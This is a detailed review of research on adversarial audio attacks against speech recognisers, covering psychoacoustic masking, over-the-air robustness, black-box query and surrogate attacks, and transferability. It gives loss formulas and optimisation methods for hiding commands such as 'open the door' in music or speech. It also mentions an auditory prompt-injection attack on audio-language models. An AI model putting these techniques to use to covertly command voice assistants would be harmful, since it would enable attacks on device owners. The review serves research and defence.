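In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used this in a targeted white-box attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound each frame contains and an older statistical model to assemble the sounds into words. The researchers fed the altered files directly into Kaldi.

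They computed the hearing thresholds with the model used for MP3 compression. At every step of gradient descent, they scaled down the change at each moment and frequency, more strongly where less room was left under the threshold. A setting called λ determined how many decibels the perturbation could exceed the thresholds by. They also used forced alignment to place the target's speech sounds where they best fit the original recording. With λ at 20 dB, the alignment reduced the word error rate, measured against the attacker's target, from 64% to 36%, and made the perturbation less audible as measured against the thresholds.

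The thresholds made the attack much harder. After 500 steps, the error rate against the target was about 2% without thresholds and 138% with λ at zero. Given up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact target in at least 91 of 100 trials at every setting tested. The 98% success rate in the abstract apparently comes from speech with λ at 40 dB, a very generous allowance. Even with λ at zero, the perturbation exceeded the thresholds in places.

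The researchers ran two listening tests with headphones in a soundproofed chamber. In one, 22 non-native English speakers transcribed 21 clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones. Nobody recovered a hidden command, and nobody recognised any speech in the clips that contained only the perturbation.

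In the other test, 30 listeners compared versions of nine recordings with the originals and rated their quality from 0 to 100. The recordings were three each of speech, music and birdsong. The versions included an unlabelled copy of the original and an attack that ignored the hearing thresholds. The researchers excluded three listeners who failed the test's standard checks. The others rated the attacks that used the thresholds significantly higher than the one that ignored them, but usually rated the original higher still. The altered versions often scored above 80 and close to the original for only one recording, which was of birdsong.

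The hidden commands were therefore unintelligible, but listeners could usually hear that something had changed. They had headphones, silence and the original recording for comparison, which made the change easier to notice than it would be for someone hearing a doctored song on the radio.

SNR was a poor guide to the best setting. It was 21.8 dB with λ at 20 dB and 19.4 dB with λ at zero, which suggests that the looser setting, 20 dB, was quieter. But λ at zero was less audible by the threshold-based measure, and listeners rated it slightly higher on average, although the difference between the two settings was not significant.

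### Reaching the target first

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser, and made masking part of the loss itself. They divided the carrier into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second. In each window they looked for frequencies loud enough to mask their neighbours and combined the effects into a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for every frequency $k$. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at that frequency, in decibels, the masking loss for a window with $K$ frequencies is

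$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big(\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\ 0\big)$$

A sound under the threshold adds nothing to the loss. In the earlier example, the 45 dB sound at 1 kHz would add nothing to the sum, and the 30 dB sound at 4 kHz would add 10. The attacker minimises $\ell_{net} + \alpha\,\ell_\theta$, where $\ell_{net}$ is low when the recogniser outputs the target phrase, $\ell_\theta$ is the masking loss, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

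Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise both losses from the start, because a large perturbation is hard to push under the thresholds. So they first set $\alpha$ to zero and searched for a perturbation that produced the target phrase, while gradually lowering a max-norm cap, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. They then removed the cap and turned on the masking loss with a small weight. Every 20 steps they raised $\alpha$ if the attack still worked, and every 50 steps they lowered it if the attack had failed. In this stage a single sample could change by any amount, as long as the perturbation moved under the thresholds.

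Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attacker's target sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. The researchers chose targets about as long as the original sentences because they considered it unrealistic to fit a much longer sentence into a short clip.

For the listening test, the researchers recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person completed 20 tasks of one type. Some heard a single clip and said whether it contained background noise. Others heard two versions of a clip and either chose the more natural one or said whether the two were identical. The researchers didn't explain what the study was for and removed three people who got obvious control questions wrong.

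Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, later asked 25 colleagues and friends very similar questions, using attacks on a different recogniser. The participants listened on their own phones and computers, 64% with headphones. In the table, "masked" means an attack that uses hearing thresholds. In the last column, guessing would give 50%.

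| Study | Audio | Heard noise or another flaw | Judged identical to the original | Original chosen over this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Unaltered | 19% | 85% | – |
| | Carlini and Wagner's method | 66% | 24% | 82% |
| | Masked | 23% | 76% | 66% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Unaltered | 18% | 90% | – |
| | Carlini and Wagner's method | 86% | 0% | 80% |
| | Masked | 64% | 44% | 80% |

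In Qin and colleagues' test, people who heard a single clip did not find the masked attacks noticeably noisier than ordinary recordings; the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. Hearing a single clip is the situation closest to a real attack. Listeners who had both versions did better than chance, so "imperceptible" is a little too strong.

Both studies are evidence against the claim that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were nearly inaudible, though not conclusive evidence, because neither used the original DeepSpeech samples. However, the 2019 paper, which Carlini co-wrote, describes the earlier perturbations as very quiet but audible.

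Ettenhofer and colleagues got a much weaker result for masking, although they used a more detailed model of hearing. Their recogniser and optimisation method were different, and most of their participants were young and probably had better hearing than average. The survey's audio player also showed a small picture of each sound, which may have helped some people spot a difference by eye. We can't tell from the two studies which of these mattered.

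The percentages also depend on which other clips listeners hear. When Qin and colleagues repeated their test with perturbations built to survive simulated room echo, listeners reported noise in 6% of unaltered clips, down from 19%. The researchers think that hearing obviously distorted clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Listeners reported noise in all the echo-resistant clips made without masking and in 83% of those made with it.

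### When the louder perturbation sounds better

Ettenhofer and colleagues' study shows most clearly that a smaller perturbation does not always sound better. The mean SNR was 22.7 dB for their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and 7.1 dB for their masked attack. At 7.1 dB, the perturbation has about a fifth of the energy of the speech, roughly 37 times as much as at 22.7 dB. Yet when listeners ranked four attacks by sound quality, with 1 as the best, the masked attack had a mean rank of 1.18 and the Carlini and Wagner version 2.58.

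SNR can still be useful for comparing perturbations of the same kind. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), which presents an attack on systems that identify speakers by voice, includes a study in which people rated altered speech. When the added sound was noise, the ratings improved gradually as the noise got quieter relative to the speech. SNR is less useful for comparing different kinds of perturbation, such as plain noise and masked noise.

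*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) concluded that research on music attacks also needs a measure closer to human judgement than the existing automatic ones. Researchers made 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips using six types of perturbation, had at least five volunteers rate each pair, and compared the ratings with those automatic measures.

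### Inaudible, unsuspicious or unintelligible

Papers on adversarial audio often conflate three claims. The first is that the change is inaudible, meaning that people can't detect it even when they compare the altered recording with the original. The second is that it is audible but not suspicious, because people take it for ordinary noise or a poor recording. The third is that it is audible, and perhaps suspicious, but people don't understand it as speech.

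The 2018 tests by the group at Ruhr-Universität Bochum mainly support the third claim, although the university's press release has "inaudible commands" in its title. A listening test by Alzantot and colleagues mainly supports the same claim. They asked 23 people to label 1,500 altered clips of single words, and the listeners chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. People therefore rarely heard the attacker's word, but the test didn't measure whether they heard the added noise, which the researchers expected them to notice as background noise. The study gives no score for unaltered clips, so we don't know how many of the remaining 9.4% of labels were mistakes people would have made anyway.

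Attackers can fairly easily keep listeners from understanding the hidden phrase. All of Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants transcribed the original speech correctly, including those who heard the attacks that sounded worst. When asked to note any words in the background, only three noticed any. One of them correctly picked out "please" from the hidden phrase "please open the door", in the attack without masking.

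Researchers have done less to test the claim that a change is unsuspicious, although it may matter most to an attacker. The noise question in Qin and colleagues' study comes closest to testing it, but asking people about noise makes them listen for it. A better test would be to play the audio to people busy with something else and ask them afterwards whether anything seemed odd.

Some later attacks rely on listeners finding nothing strange about the added sound, even though they may well hear it. Ettenhofer and colleagues mention a 2020 attack whose designers shaped the perturbation like natural background sounds such as bird chirps. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made theirs resemble the echo of a room.

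Chen and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but they didn't test this on human listeners. They report SNRs above 28 dB and a score of 3.16 for speech on PESQ, an algorithm that predicts how people would rate speech quality. For both figures, they compared the altered audio with a version of the original that already had echo added, so the figures don't measure the echo itself, which could be the most noticeable part of the change. They didn't compare their method with masking because, they say, simple filtering can remove masked noise.

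## Attacks played through a loudspeaker

An altered recording played aloud passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone before it reaches the recogniser, and each of these changes the sound. Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) show in *Metamorph* that these changes can make an attack like Carlini and Wagner's fail. They altered a recording of "this is for you" so that DeepSpeech transcribed the file as "power off". When they played the file through a loudspeaker, DeepSpeech transcribed it as "this is fo youd", so the perturbation still caused errors but no longer produced the attacker's phrase.

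### What happens between loudspeaker and microphone

Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. To study this effect alone, Chen and colleagues worked in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb sound, and put several receivers half a metre from a high-end loudspeaker. Between 2 and 4 kHz, the response of an iPhone 8 varied by 6 dB and that of a Samsung S7 by 3 dB. Even without echoes, every transcript of the altered audio contained wrong characters. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) treats playing a sound in such a chamber as equivalent to feeding the file directly into the recogniser, but this result suggests that an attack is harder when the sound is played.

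Distance makes the sound quieter, which does little harm in itself because recognisers usually normalise the volume. Echoes are a bigger problem. An echo that travels 34 cm further than the direct sound arrives about a millisecond later. That delay is one full cycle at 1,000 Hz, so the echo reinforces the direct sound, but one and a half cycles at 1,500 Hz, where the echo partly cancels it. If the echo has half the amplitude of the direct sound, the microphone receives 1,000 Hz at 1.5 times its direct amplitude and 1,500 Hz at half, a difference of 9.5 dB. Moving the phone a few centimetres changes which frequencies are weakened.

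The room impulse response $h$ describes all the echoes between one loudspeaker position and one microphone position. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. For any other sound $x$, the recording is approximately

$$x_h(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h(k)\,x(n-k)$$

where $M$ is the length of the impulse response in samples. This operation is called convolution, written $x * h$. In the example with one echo, and ignoring the time the direct sound takes to arrive, $h$ is 1 at $k=0$, 0.5 at $k=16$ and zero elsewhere. A perturbation that adds 100 to one sample therefore adds 100 to one recorded sample and 50 to the sample 16 places later. Real rooms have thousands of echoes. Schönherr and colleagues measured how long sound took to fade by 60 dB, and got 0.64 seconds in an office and 0.80 seconds in a lecture room. In the office, traces of each sample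 therefore spread over about 10,000 later ones.

The room and the electronics also add noise. The recording rarely starts at the same point as the attacker's file, so the recogniser cuts the sound into frames at different places. Liu and colleagues list such shifts among the difficulties specific to attacks on audio.

Ordinary speech mostly remains recognisable after the same changes. In simulated rooms, Qin and colleagues found that Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered speech rose from about 4% to 15%, while the success rates of Carlini and Wagner's method and of Qin and colleagues' own masked attack fell from 100% to zero. The attacks probably failed because the search for the quietest perturbation leaves no margin for changes in the sound.

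### Averaging over many rooms

Attackers who want such a margin mostly use expectation over transformation, a method from research on images. Its best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle from almost every angle. The designers optimised the turtle's surface for many views at once. For sound, the attacker replaces the views with rooms:

$$\text{minimise } \ \mathbb{E}_{h,\,w}\Big[\ell\big((x+\delta)*h + w,\ t\big)\Big] \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

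Here $\ell$ is the recogniser's loss for the target phrase $t$, $h$ is a random impulse response, $w$ is random noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over both. The attacker looks for one perturbation that produces the target phrase in as many simulated recordings as possible. Convolution consists only of multiplication and addition, so the gradient through it is easy to compute.

Attackers cannot average over every room, so they use a sample. Qin and colleagues simulated a new room for each step of gradient descent. Schönherr and colleagues simulated a new one every ten steps, varying the room's size, its echo and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Chen and colleagues averaged over 370 impulse responses that other researchers had measured in real rooms.

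Preparing for many rooms makes the perturbation louder. Suppose that adding a tone at either 1,000 Hz or 1,500 Hz would produce the target phrase, but one room cancels the first tone and another cancels the second. An attacker who knows the room can add only the tone it doesn't cancel, but one who doesn't know has to add both, which takes twice the energy. For each room on a list, a perturbation that works in all of them must be at least as loud as the quietest one that works in that room. Expectation over transformation optimizes the average result across rooms, so the perturbation can fail in some of them, but a high average still requires success in most. Qin and colleagues first found a perturbation that worked in one random room, and then had to raise the cap on its size to make it work in several.

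Playback through a loudspeaker can require a much stronger perturbation, even when the attacker prepares only for noise. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands in songs to attack Kaldi. When they fed the files in directly, two of the commands had average signal-to-noise ratios of 14.8 and 15.8 dB. For loudspeaker playback, they added random noise during the optimisation, and the ratios fell to 1.3 and 1.7 dB, which means the perturbation needed more than 20 times as much energy relative to the song.

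Simulating rooms as well as noise can make a quieter perturbation work. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, combined 615 measured impulse responses with random noise and a filter that restricted the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where they had seen less distortion. None of the three techniques worked alone. The filter and the noise together produced a working attack, but the ratio of music to perturbation was about −4 dB, so the perturbation was stronger than the music meant to hide it. Adding the impulse responses raised the ratio to 9.3 dB for one piece of music and 11.8 dB for the other, presumably because the perturbation could then be optimised for the changes that rooms cause and no longer needed a large margin against every kind of change.

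### Five tests

The main demonstrations from 2018 to 2020 differ in almost every respect, including how they count success. All assume full access to the recogniser.

| Attack | Recogniser and carrier | Target phrases | Where tested | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi; songs | 10 and 12 words | One meeting room, 1.5 m | Number of plays not stated | 60–96% of words |
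| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech; 4-second music clips | 2 or 3 words | One meeting room, 0.5 m | 6 examples, 10 plays each | 100% of plays |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo; speech | Full sentences | 100 simulated rooms | 100 recordings | 63–65%, or 50% with masking |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi; mainly speech | Length not given | A laboratory and three other rooms, mostly 2–4 m | 20 examples per condition, 5 plays each | 0–5 of 20 examples |
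| Chen and colleagues | DeepSpeech; speech and music | Up to 10 characters a second | 29 positions in an office building, 0.5–8 m | 100 plays of each example per position | 100% up to 5 m, 90% at 6 m, 50% at 8 m |

Yuan and colleagues did not know of any commercial device that ran on Kaldi, so they recorded the songs with an iPhone and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Their success rate is the share of the command's words that Kaldi got right. One command, "Echo ask Capital One to make a credit card payment", has ten words, so its best score of 90% could mean that Kaldi got one word wrong every time. Results also varied between loudspeakers. The other command, to call a nine-digit number, scored 96% through a portable speaker but 60% through a laptop.

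The attackers had first measured the noise of their own equipment by playing songs in a quiet room and comparing the recordings with the originals. They expected audio based on these measurements to work only with the same devices, so they switched to random noise. No version simulated echoes, and the test took place in a single room, so we can't tell how well the songs would have worked elsewhere.

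Yakura and Sakuma got their three phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") transcribed exactly in all ten plays, in both pieces of music. The same audio worked every time when they broadcast it by FM radio and recorded the output of a portable receiver. But they chose the examples by testing them in the room. For each combination of music and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version that works 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. With so many versions to choose from, the 100% rate is probably a little too high, and the paper doesn't report testing the chosen versions again. An attacker without access to the room could still use the general method, but would have to guess how loud to make the perturbation.

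### Rooms the attacker has not seen

Qin and colleagues tested their audio in simulated rooms that they had not used to prepare it, but they drew those rooms from the same random distribution as the training rooms. A simulator also leaves out the quirks of real loudspeakers and microphones. They say that their examples do not fully work over the air. Their result shows that one perturbation can work under many patterns of echo, which is necessary but not sufficient for a physical attack.

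Schönherr and colleagues also simulated simple box-shaped rooms, but then played the results in real rooms. In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, at most 5 of 20 examples produced exactly the target phrase, apparently in at least one of five plays. When the echo took 0.65 seconds to fade instead of 0.42, none of these examples worked. Simulating half a second of echo instead of about 30 milliseconds made 2 of 20 work, but it also made the perturbation louder. The researchers also tried an office, a meeting room and a lecture room, where one or two examples in 20 worked. With the direct path blocked, the attack succeeded only in the office, with the loudspeaker outside the open door.

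They argue that these numbers are good enough, because an attacker can prepare many examples, keep the most robust and needs only one to work. This is reasonable if the attacker has the same recogniser and can test the examples in a room of their own. But most of the examples failed in every room, so the result is much weaker than the claim that they "remain robust".

The same paper compares audio prepared for random rooms with audio prepared for the laboratory's own dimensions, and concludes that the attacker is better off not knowing the room. The results give little support for this, though they also show no clear benefit from knowing the room. For speech, the error rate against the target phrase was lower with random rooms, at 42% compared with 65%. But the researchers count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly, and by that standard each version succeeded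 with 6 out of 60 examples across speech, music and birdsong.

Chen and colleagues report by far the strongest results in unknown rooms. None of their 370 impulse responses came from the building where they tested, and all covered distances of 3 metres or less. Plain averaging over these responses worked reliably only up to about a metre. It succeeded about 60% of the time at 2 metres and never at greater distances. The researchers suspected that the perturbation had adapted to quirks of the 370 measurements. For many letters, the probability DeepSpeech assigned fell from about 0.9 in the original file to about 0.1 after playback.

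They therefore added a second neural network, which tries to work out from the features of the altered audio which of 21 environments the impulse response came from. The attacker minimises

$$L = L_{ctc} + \gamma L_{of} - \beta L_d$$

$L_{ctc}$ is the average CTC loss of the target phrase over all the impulse responses, and $L_d$ is the second network's loss. Because of the minus sign, the optimiser favours perturbations that raise $L_d$, and these depend less on any particular environment. $L_{of}$ penalises a perturbation if a little added noise changes the recogniser's output, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights. With these additions, the attack never failed within 5 metres when the loudspeaker had a clear line to the phone. Without a clear line, its success rate exceeded 85% at 11 of 20 positions.

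It is unclear why this attack did so much better than the one by Schönherr and colleagues. The recognisers were different, one group used measured rooms and the other simulated ones, and only one group had the second network. The percentages also aren't comparable, because one is a share of plays and the other a share of examples. An independent test of both methods on one recogniser in the same rooms would help.

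### How practical the attacks are

Audio played through the air can carry much less text than audio supplied as a file. Chen and colleagues kept to one character for every five of DeepSpeech's frames, or 10 characters a second, whereas Carlini and Wagner reached 50 a second with files. When Chen's group tried to fit in more text, both the success rate and the sound quality fell. Short phrases can still be useful to an attacker, since "open the door" has only three words. Preparing six seconds of audio took Chen's group five to seven hours on one graphics card, so the attacker has to choose the phrase well in advance.

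The test rooms were mostly quiet. Yuan and colleagues left out varied background noise, partly because a recogniser in a noisy restaurant may miss even a genuine command. Chen and colleagues played their examples at 75 dB over background music of 35 to 50 dB, and the attack still worked. But when they mixed noise into the files digitally, human voices did the most damage, and accuracy dropped quickly once the voices were less than about 26 dB below the attack. For an attack played at 75 dB, that means voices of about 50 dB at the microphone. An attacker can wait for a quiet moment or turn up the volume, though a louder sound is easier to notice.

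The attack's success also depended on the phone. At 5 metres, it worked almost every time on three of the four phones tested, but only about 65% of the time on the cheapest, a Nexus 5X.

People can usually hear these perturbations. When Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 50 volunteers, the volunteers judged only 2% to 12% of the altered clips to be the same quality as the originals. When they heard clips in random order, they accepted 89% of the originals as originals, but only 20% to 42% of the altered clips. Chen and colleagues still describe the perturbations as imperceptible, citing the share of clips in which volunteers noticed no change in the *words*, which was up to 99.5%. Yuan and colleagues found that 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs made for playback. For Yakura and Sakuma's music, 32% to 56% did, depending on the clip.

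Listeners may still not suspect an attack. Volunteers in *Metamorph* attributed the noise to the equipment, such as a cheap speaker or microphone, in about 90% of their explanations. Listeners to the other two attacks did not identify the hidden phrase. Even when Yakura and Sakuma offered eight phrases to choose from, at most 2 of 25 people picked the right one for any clip. Masking can make the noise less obvious, but with it Schönherr and colleagues got only 2 of 20 examples to work, and only when they simulated the longest echoes. Chen and colleagues made a better-sounding version of their attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time up to 3 metres but only about 5% at 8 metres.

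DeepSpeech, Lingvo and the version of Kaldi in these tests are now old, so success against them is weak evidence about current recognisers. Newer designs are also vulnerable, however. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 study covers 13 open recognisers including Whisper, report over-the-air success rates of 91.5% for inserting a chosen cue before the transcript and 89.5% for replacing the transcript. They also use expectation over transformation, but they add an adversarial prefix to the speech, whereas the five earlier attacks require the attacker to supply the whole recording.

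Getting the recogniser's parameters is probably a bigger obstacle for attackers than the room's acoustics, because the makers of commercial assistants don't usually publish them. *Devil's Whisper*, an attack from 2020, didn't need the parameters and worked against several commercial devices, though Schönherr and colleagues point out that people can make out its hidden commands once they know what to listen for.

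## Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who lacks a recogniser's parameters can't compute a gradient through it, so the possible attacks depend on what the system returns. The most useful output is the full table of probabilities. Some commercial services return the transcript with a confidence score, a single estimate of how likely the transcript is to be right. Others return only the transcript. Sometimes the attacker can't send any test audio, for instance when a voice assistant has no public interface for recordings.

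An attacker can prepare audio under these conditions in two ways. The first is to query the system many times, changing the audio slightly each time and keeping the changes that help. The second is to prepare the audio on a surrogate, a model whose parameters the attacker has, and hope that it transfers to the target system. Transfer needs few queries or none, but it only works if both models respond to the same changes.

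### Searching with output probabilities

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech without using its parameters. They calculated the CTC loss of the target phrase from the model's output probabilities and searched for audio that lowered the loss. The search began with a genetic algorithm like the one Alzantot and colleagues had used on single words. Taori's group restricted the random noise mostly to frequencies above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive, and added noise to more of the samples whenever the score stopped improving.

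Random changes work well as long as many different changes would help. Near the end, the audio needs only a few precise adjustments. Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the attack therefore estimates the gradient. It raises one sample $x_i$ by a small amount $h$ and measures how the loss $L$ changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

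Here $e_i$ is 1 at sample $i$ and zero everywhere else. A full estimate for five seconds of audio would take 80,000 queries per step. An attacker with the parameters gets the whole gradient from one backward pass. Taori and colleagues used only 100 randomly chosen samples per step.

They ran the attack on 100 Common Voice recordings with random two-word targets. After 3,000 generations, 35% of the transcripts matched the target exactly, and the average transcript was 2.3 character edits away from it. Their reported 89% similarity between transcript and target overstates the match, because they divide the number of edits by the length of the original transcript rather than the target. For a target of ten letters, 2.3 edits are nearly a quarter of the phrase. The altered audio had a 94.6% correlation with the original. If the added noise is unrelated to the speech, that corresponds to a signal-to-noise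 ratio of only about 9 dB.

This attack took about 300,000 queries, according to a comparison in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). A later attack with the same access nearly always succeeded and took a similar number of queries. But both attacks need the probabilities from the network's last layer, which makers of closed systems have little reason to provide.

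### Searching with only the transcript

If the attacker sees only the transcript, a failed attempt gives no sign of how close it came. Zheng and colleagues' attack, Occam, gets around this by starting from audio that already succeeds. A speech synthesiser reads the target phrase aloud, and the service transcribes it correctly. The attacker then moves this recording towards the carrier $x$ without losing the transcript. In symbols, they minimise

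$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } f(x') = t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f(x')$ is the transcript, $t$ is the target phrase and $D$ is the distance between the two recordings.

Occam first blends the carrier with a recording that already produces the target phrase. If an even mix still produces the phrase, it tries a mix with more of the carrier, and if not, one with less. Each query halves the remaining range, so 15 queries fix the proportions to about one part in 30,000. To get closer to the carrier, the attacker has to change individual samples. Occam makes small random changes biased towards the carrier, and keeps those that bring the audio closer without changing the transcript. It also records which directions have worked and favours them later. Searching tens of thousands of samples at once is too hard, so Occam divides them into groups,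 works on one group at a time and regroups them as the search goes on.

Zheng and colleagues tried ten short commands, such as "open the door", on each of five commercial services, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. They allowed 30,000 queries, or 10,000 for Google, and succeeded in all 50 cases. This success rate is not very informative, since the search starts from audio that already produces the command. Five other transcript-only methods also succeeded every time.

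Occam's low distortion distinguishes it from the other five. Its average SNR was 14.4 dB, compared with 6.2 to 8.5 dB for the others. At 14.4 dB, the perturbation has about 1/27 of the carrier's energy. Occam's SNR ranged from 10.7 dB on Microsoft's service to 17.8 dB on Alibaba's. These figures don't show whether a listener could still make out traces of the spoken command that the search started from.

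The attack also requires a lot of audio. If each clip lasts five seconds, 30,000 queries amount to about 42 hours for one hidden command, nearly all of it variations on the same recording. A provider that looked for this pattern could probably find it. The attack delivers its audio as a file, so the audio would have to be made more robust to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

### Imitating a commercial service

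In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used far fewer queries and did attack devices over the air. They hid commands in songs and tested them in 2019 on assistants from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. At first they relied on transfer alone, optimising the songs on an open Kaldi model. All ten commands worked on Google's model for phone calls, but none worked on its model for spoken commands. On services from Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, between one and three of the ten worked.

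They then trained a surrogate for each service, which only had to imitate how the service handled a few commands. The researchers synthesised the commands in 14 voices, varied the speed, added noise and sent the clips to the service in about 1,500 queries. They kept the clips that the service still transcribed correctly, in most cases with high confidence. Services differ in which distorted clips they can handle, so the clips they kept reflect how that particular service behaves. The researchers trained the surrogate, a small recogniser, on these clips and about seven hours of ordinary speech.

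The attack alternates between two models. It optimises the song on the large Kaldi model to bring it close to the command, then on the small surrogate to adapt it to the service. The attacker occasionally sends a candidate to the service to see if it works. The figure of 1,500 queries covers the surrogate's training but not these checks.

With this method, all ten commands worked on both Google models and on the Microsoft and IBM services. Only four worked on Amazon's transcription service, which also failed on some ordinary synthesised versions of the same commands. Over the air, 49 of 50 commands worked, including all ten on the Amazon Echo. Chen and colleagues used a lenient rule, counting a command as successful if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays, but 38 of the 50 worked in more than a third of plays.

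Both models seem necessary. In a test of four Google commands, a surrogate trained with 5,100 queries and used alone succeeded on one. The pair of models also succeeded on only one when the small model had no training data from the service. Four commands are too few to measure how much each part contributes.

These results are for the services as they were in 2019. Seven of the altered songs also worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019, but by July they no longer did. Chen and colleagues suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech mixed with music. When Zheng's group later reproduced *Devil's Whisper* on five services, the attack succeeded for 27 of 50 commands. The group had to skip the filtering step on three of the services because they return no confidence scores. But even on Google, which does return them, only five of ten commands worked.

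Zheng and colleagues also designed an attack, NI-Occam, that sends no queries. They optimised music on Kaldi alone, adding strong noise at first and gradually reducing it. The noise drowns out the music, so the optimiser has to recreate the features of the spoken command. They reasoned that other recognisers would also respond to those features because real speech contains them. Of 50 commands, 26 worked within three plays in a quiet laboratory with a loudspeaker 15 cm from the device.

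The obvious alternative is to mix a recording of the command into the music. At a slightly louder level, this worked for 10 of 50 commands, and more than 80% of volunteers understood most of the command the first time they heard it. With NI-Occam, between 4% and 12% understood that much, depending on the device the audio was made for, although more than a quarter heard somebody talking.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Delivery | Success | Average SNR |
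|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Output probabilities | About 300,000 | File | 35% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Transcript and confidence score | About 1,500, plus checks | File | 44 of 50 commands | 9–13 dB |
| | | | Loudspeaker | 49 of 50, in at least 2 of up to 30 plays | 8–12 dB |
| Occam | Transcript | 10,000–30,000 | File | 50 of 50 | 14 dB |
| NI-Occam | Nothing | None | Loudspeaker | 26 of 50, in at least 1 of 3 plays | 10 dB |

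### The case against transfer

NI-Occam's designers took this approach because ordinary adversarial audio had transferred poorly. Abdullah and colleagues tested this for their 2020 survey, *The Faults in our ASRs*. They made 30,000 altered recordings meant to be transcribed as "transfer money to my account" and fed them to other copies of the same recogniser. Eight copies had different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, and one had the same seed as the original. They concluded that none of the optimisation attacks they tried would generally transfer, even between copies of one recogniser.

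Transfer did occur when the task was much easier. The target was the recogniser's own second choice for the recording, a phrase very close to the correct transcript. When optimisation stopped as soon as the attack worked, 6.5% of the examples transferred. When it continued, allowing more distortion, 40% did. A small difference between two models is enough to break an attack that only just succeeds, as is a little room echo.

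Abdullah and colleagues blame the graphics processors used for training. These processors add up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so rounding errors differ, and the differences grow over a long training run. This explains why two networks with the same seed end up different, but not why such differences defeat attacks on speech when attacks on images often transfer between networks that differ much more. Chen and colleagues cite a surrogate attack on commercial image classifiers that transferred more than 90% of the time after 800 queries.

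A 2022 study by Abdullah's group used a model that recognises single commands to examine which features of recognisers limit transfer. According to *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), it identified recurrent networks and vocabulary size as two of the factors. Both are plausible, because a recurrent network carries small discrepancies forward to later frames, and a larger vocabulary gives the second model more ways to output something other than the target.

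*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) instead attributes the failures mainly to perturbations that fit the surrogate too closely, not to differences between the models. In its test, 5 of 10 commands prepared on one version of DeepSpeech transferred to other models at a moderate noise level. The targets included other DeepSpeech versions and Microsoft's service. The researchers looked at the top five transcripts from Microsoft's service, so their criterion for success was looser than the usual one if they counted lower-ranked matches.

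The attacks described so far are targeted. Untargeted attacks should transfer more easily, since any error will do, but it is easy to mistake the effect of noise for transfer. In *Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues made audio with Carlini and Wagner's method on DeepSpeech and tested it on four other recognisers. Kaldi's word error rate rose from 32% to 49%, and CMU Sphinx's from 35% to 85%. But when they mixed the original speech with a reversed copy of itself, 15 dB quieter, the error rates were 48% for Kaldi and 68% for Sphinx. Much of the increase may therefore come from the added sound and not from anything specific to DeepSpeech.

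### Models with similar pretraining

The strongest evidence for targeted transfer comes from *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), which studied recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. Such a model first learns from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden stretches of audio from the rest, and then learns to transcribe from a smaller labelled set. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are widely used examples.

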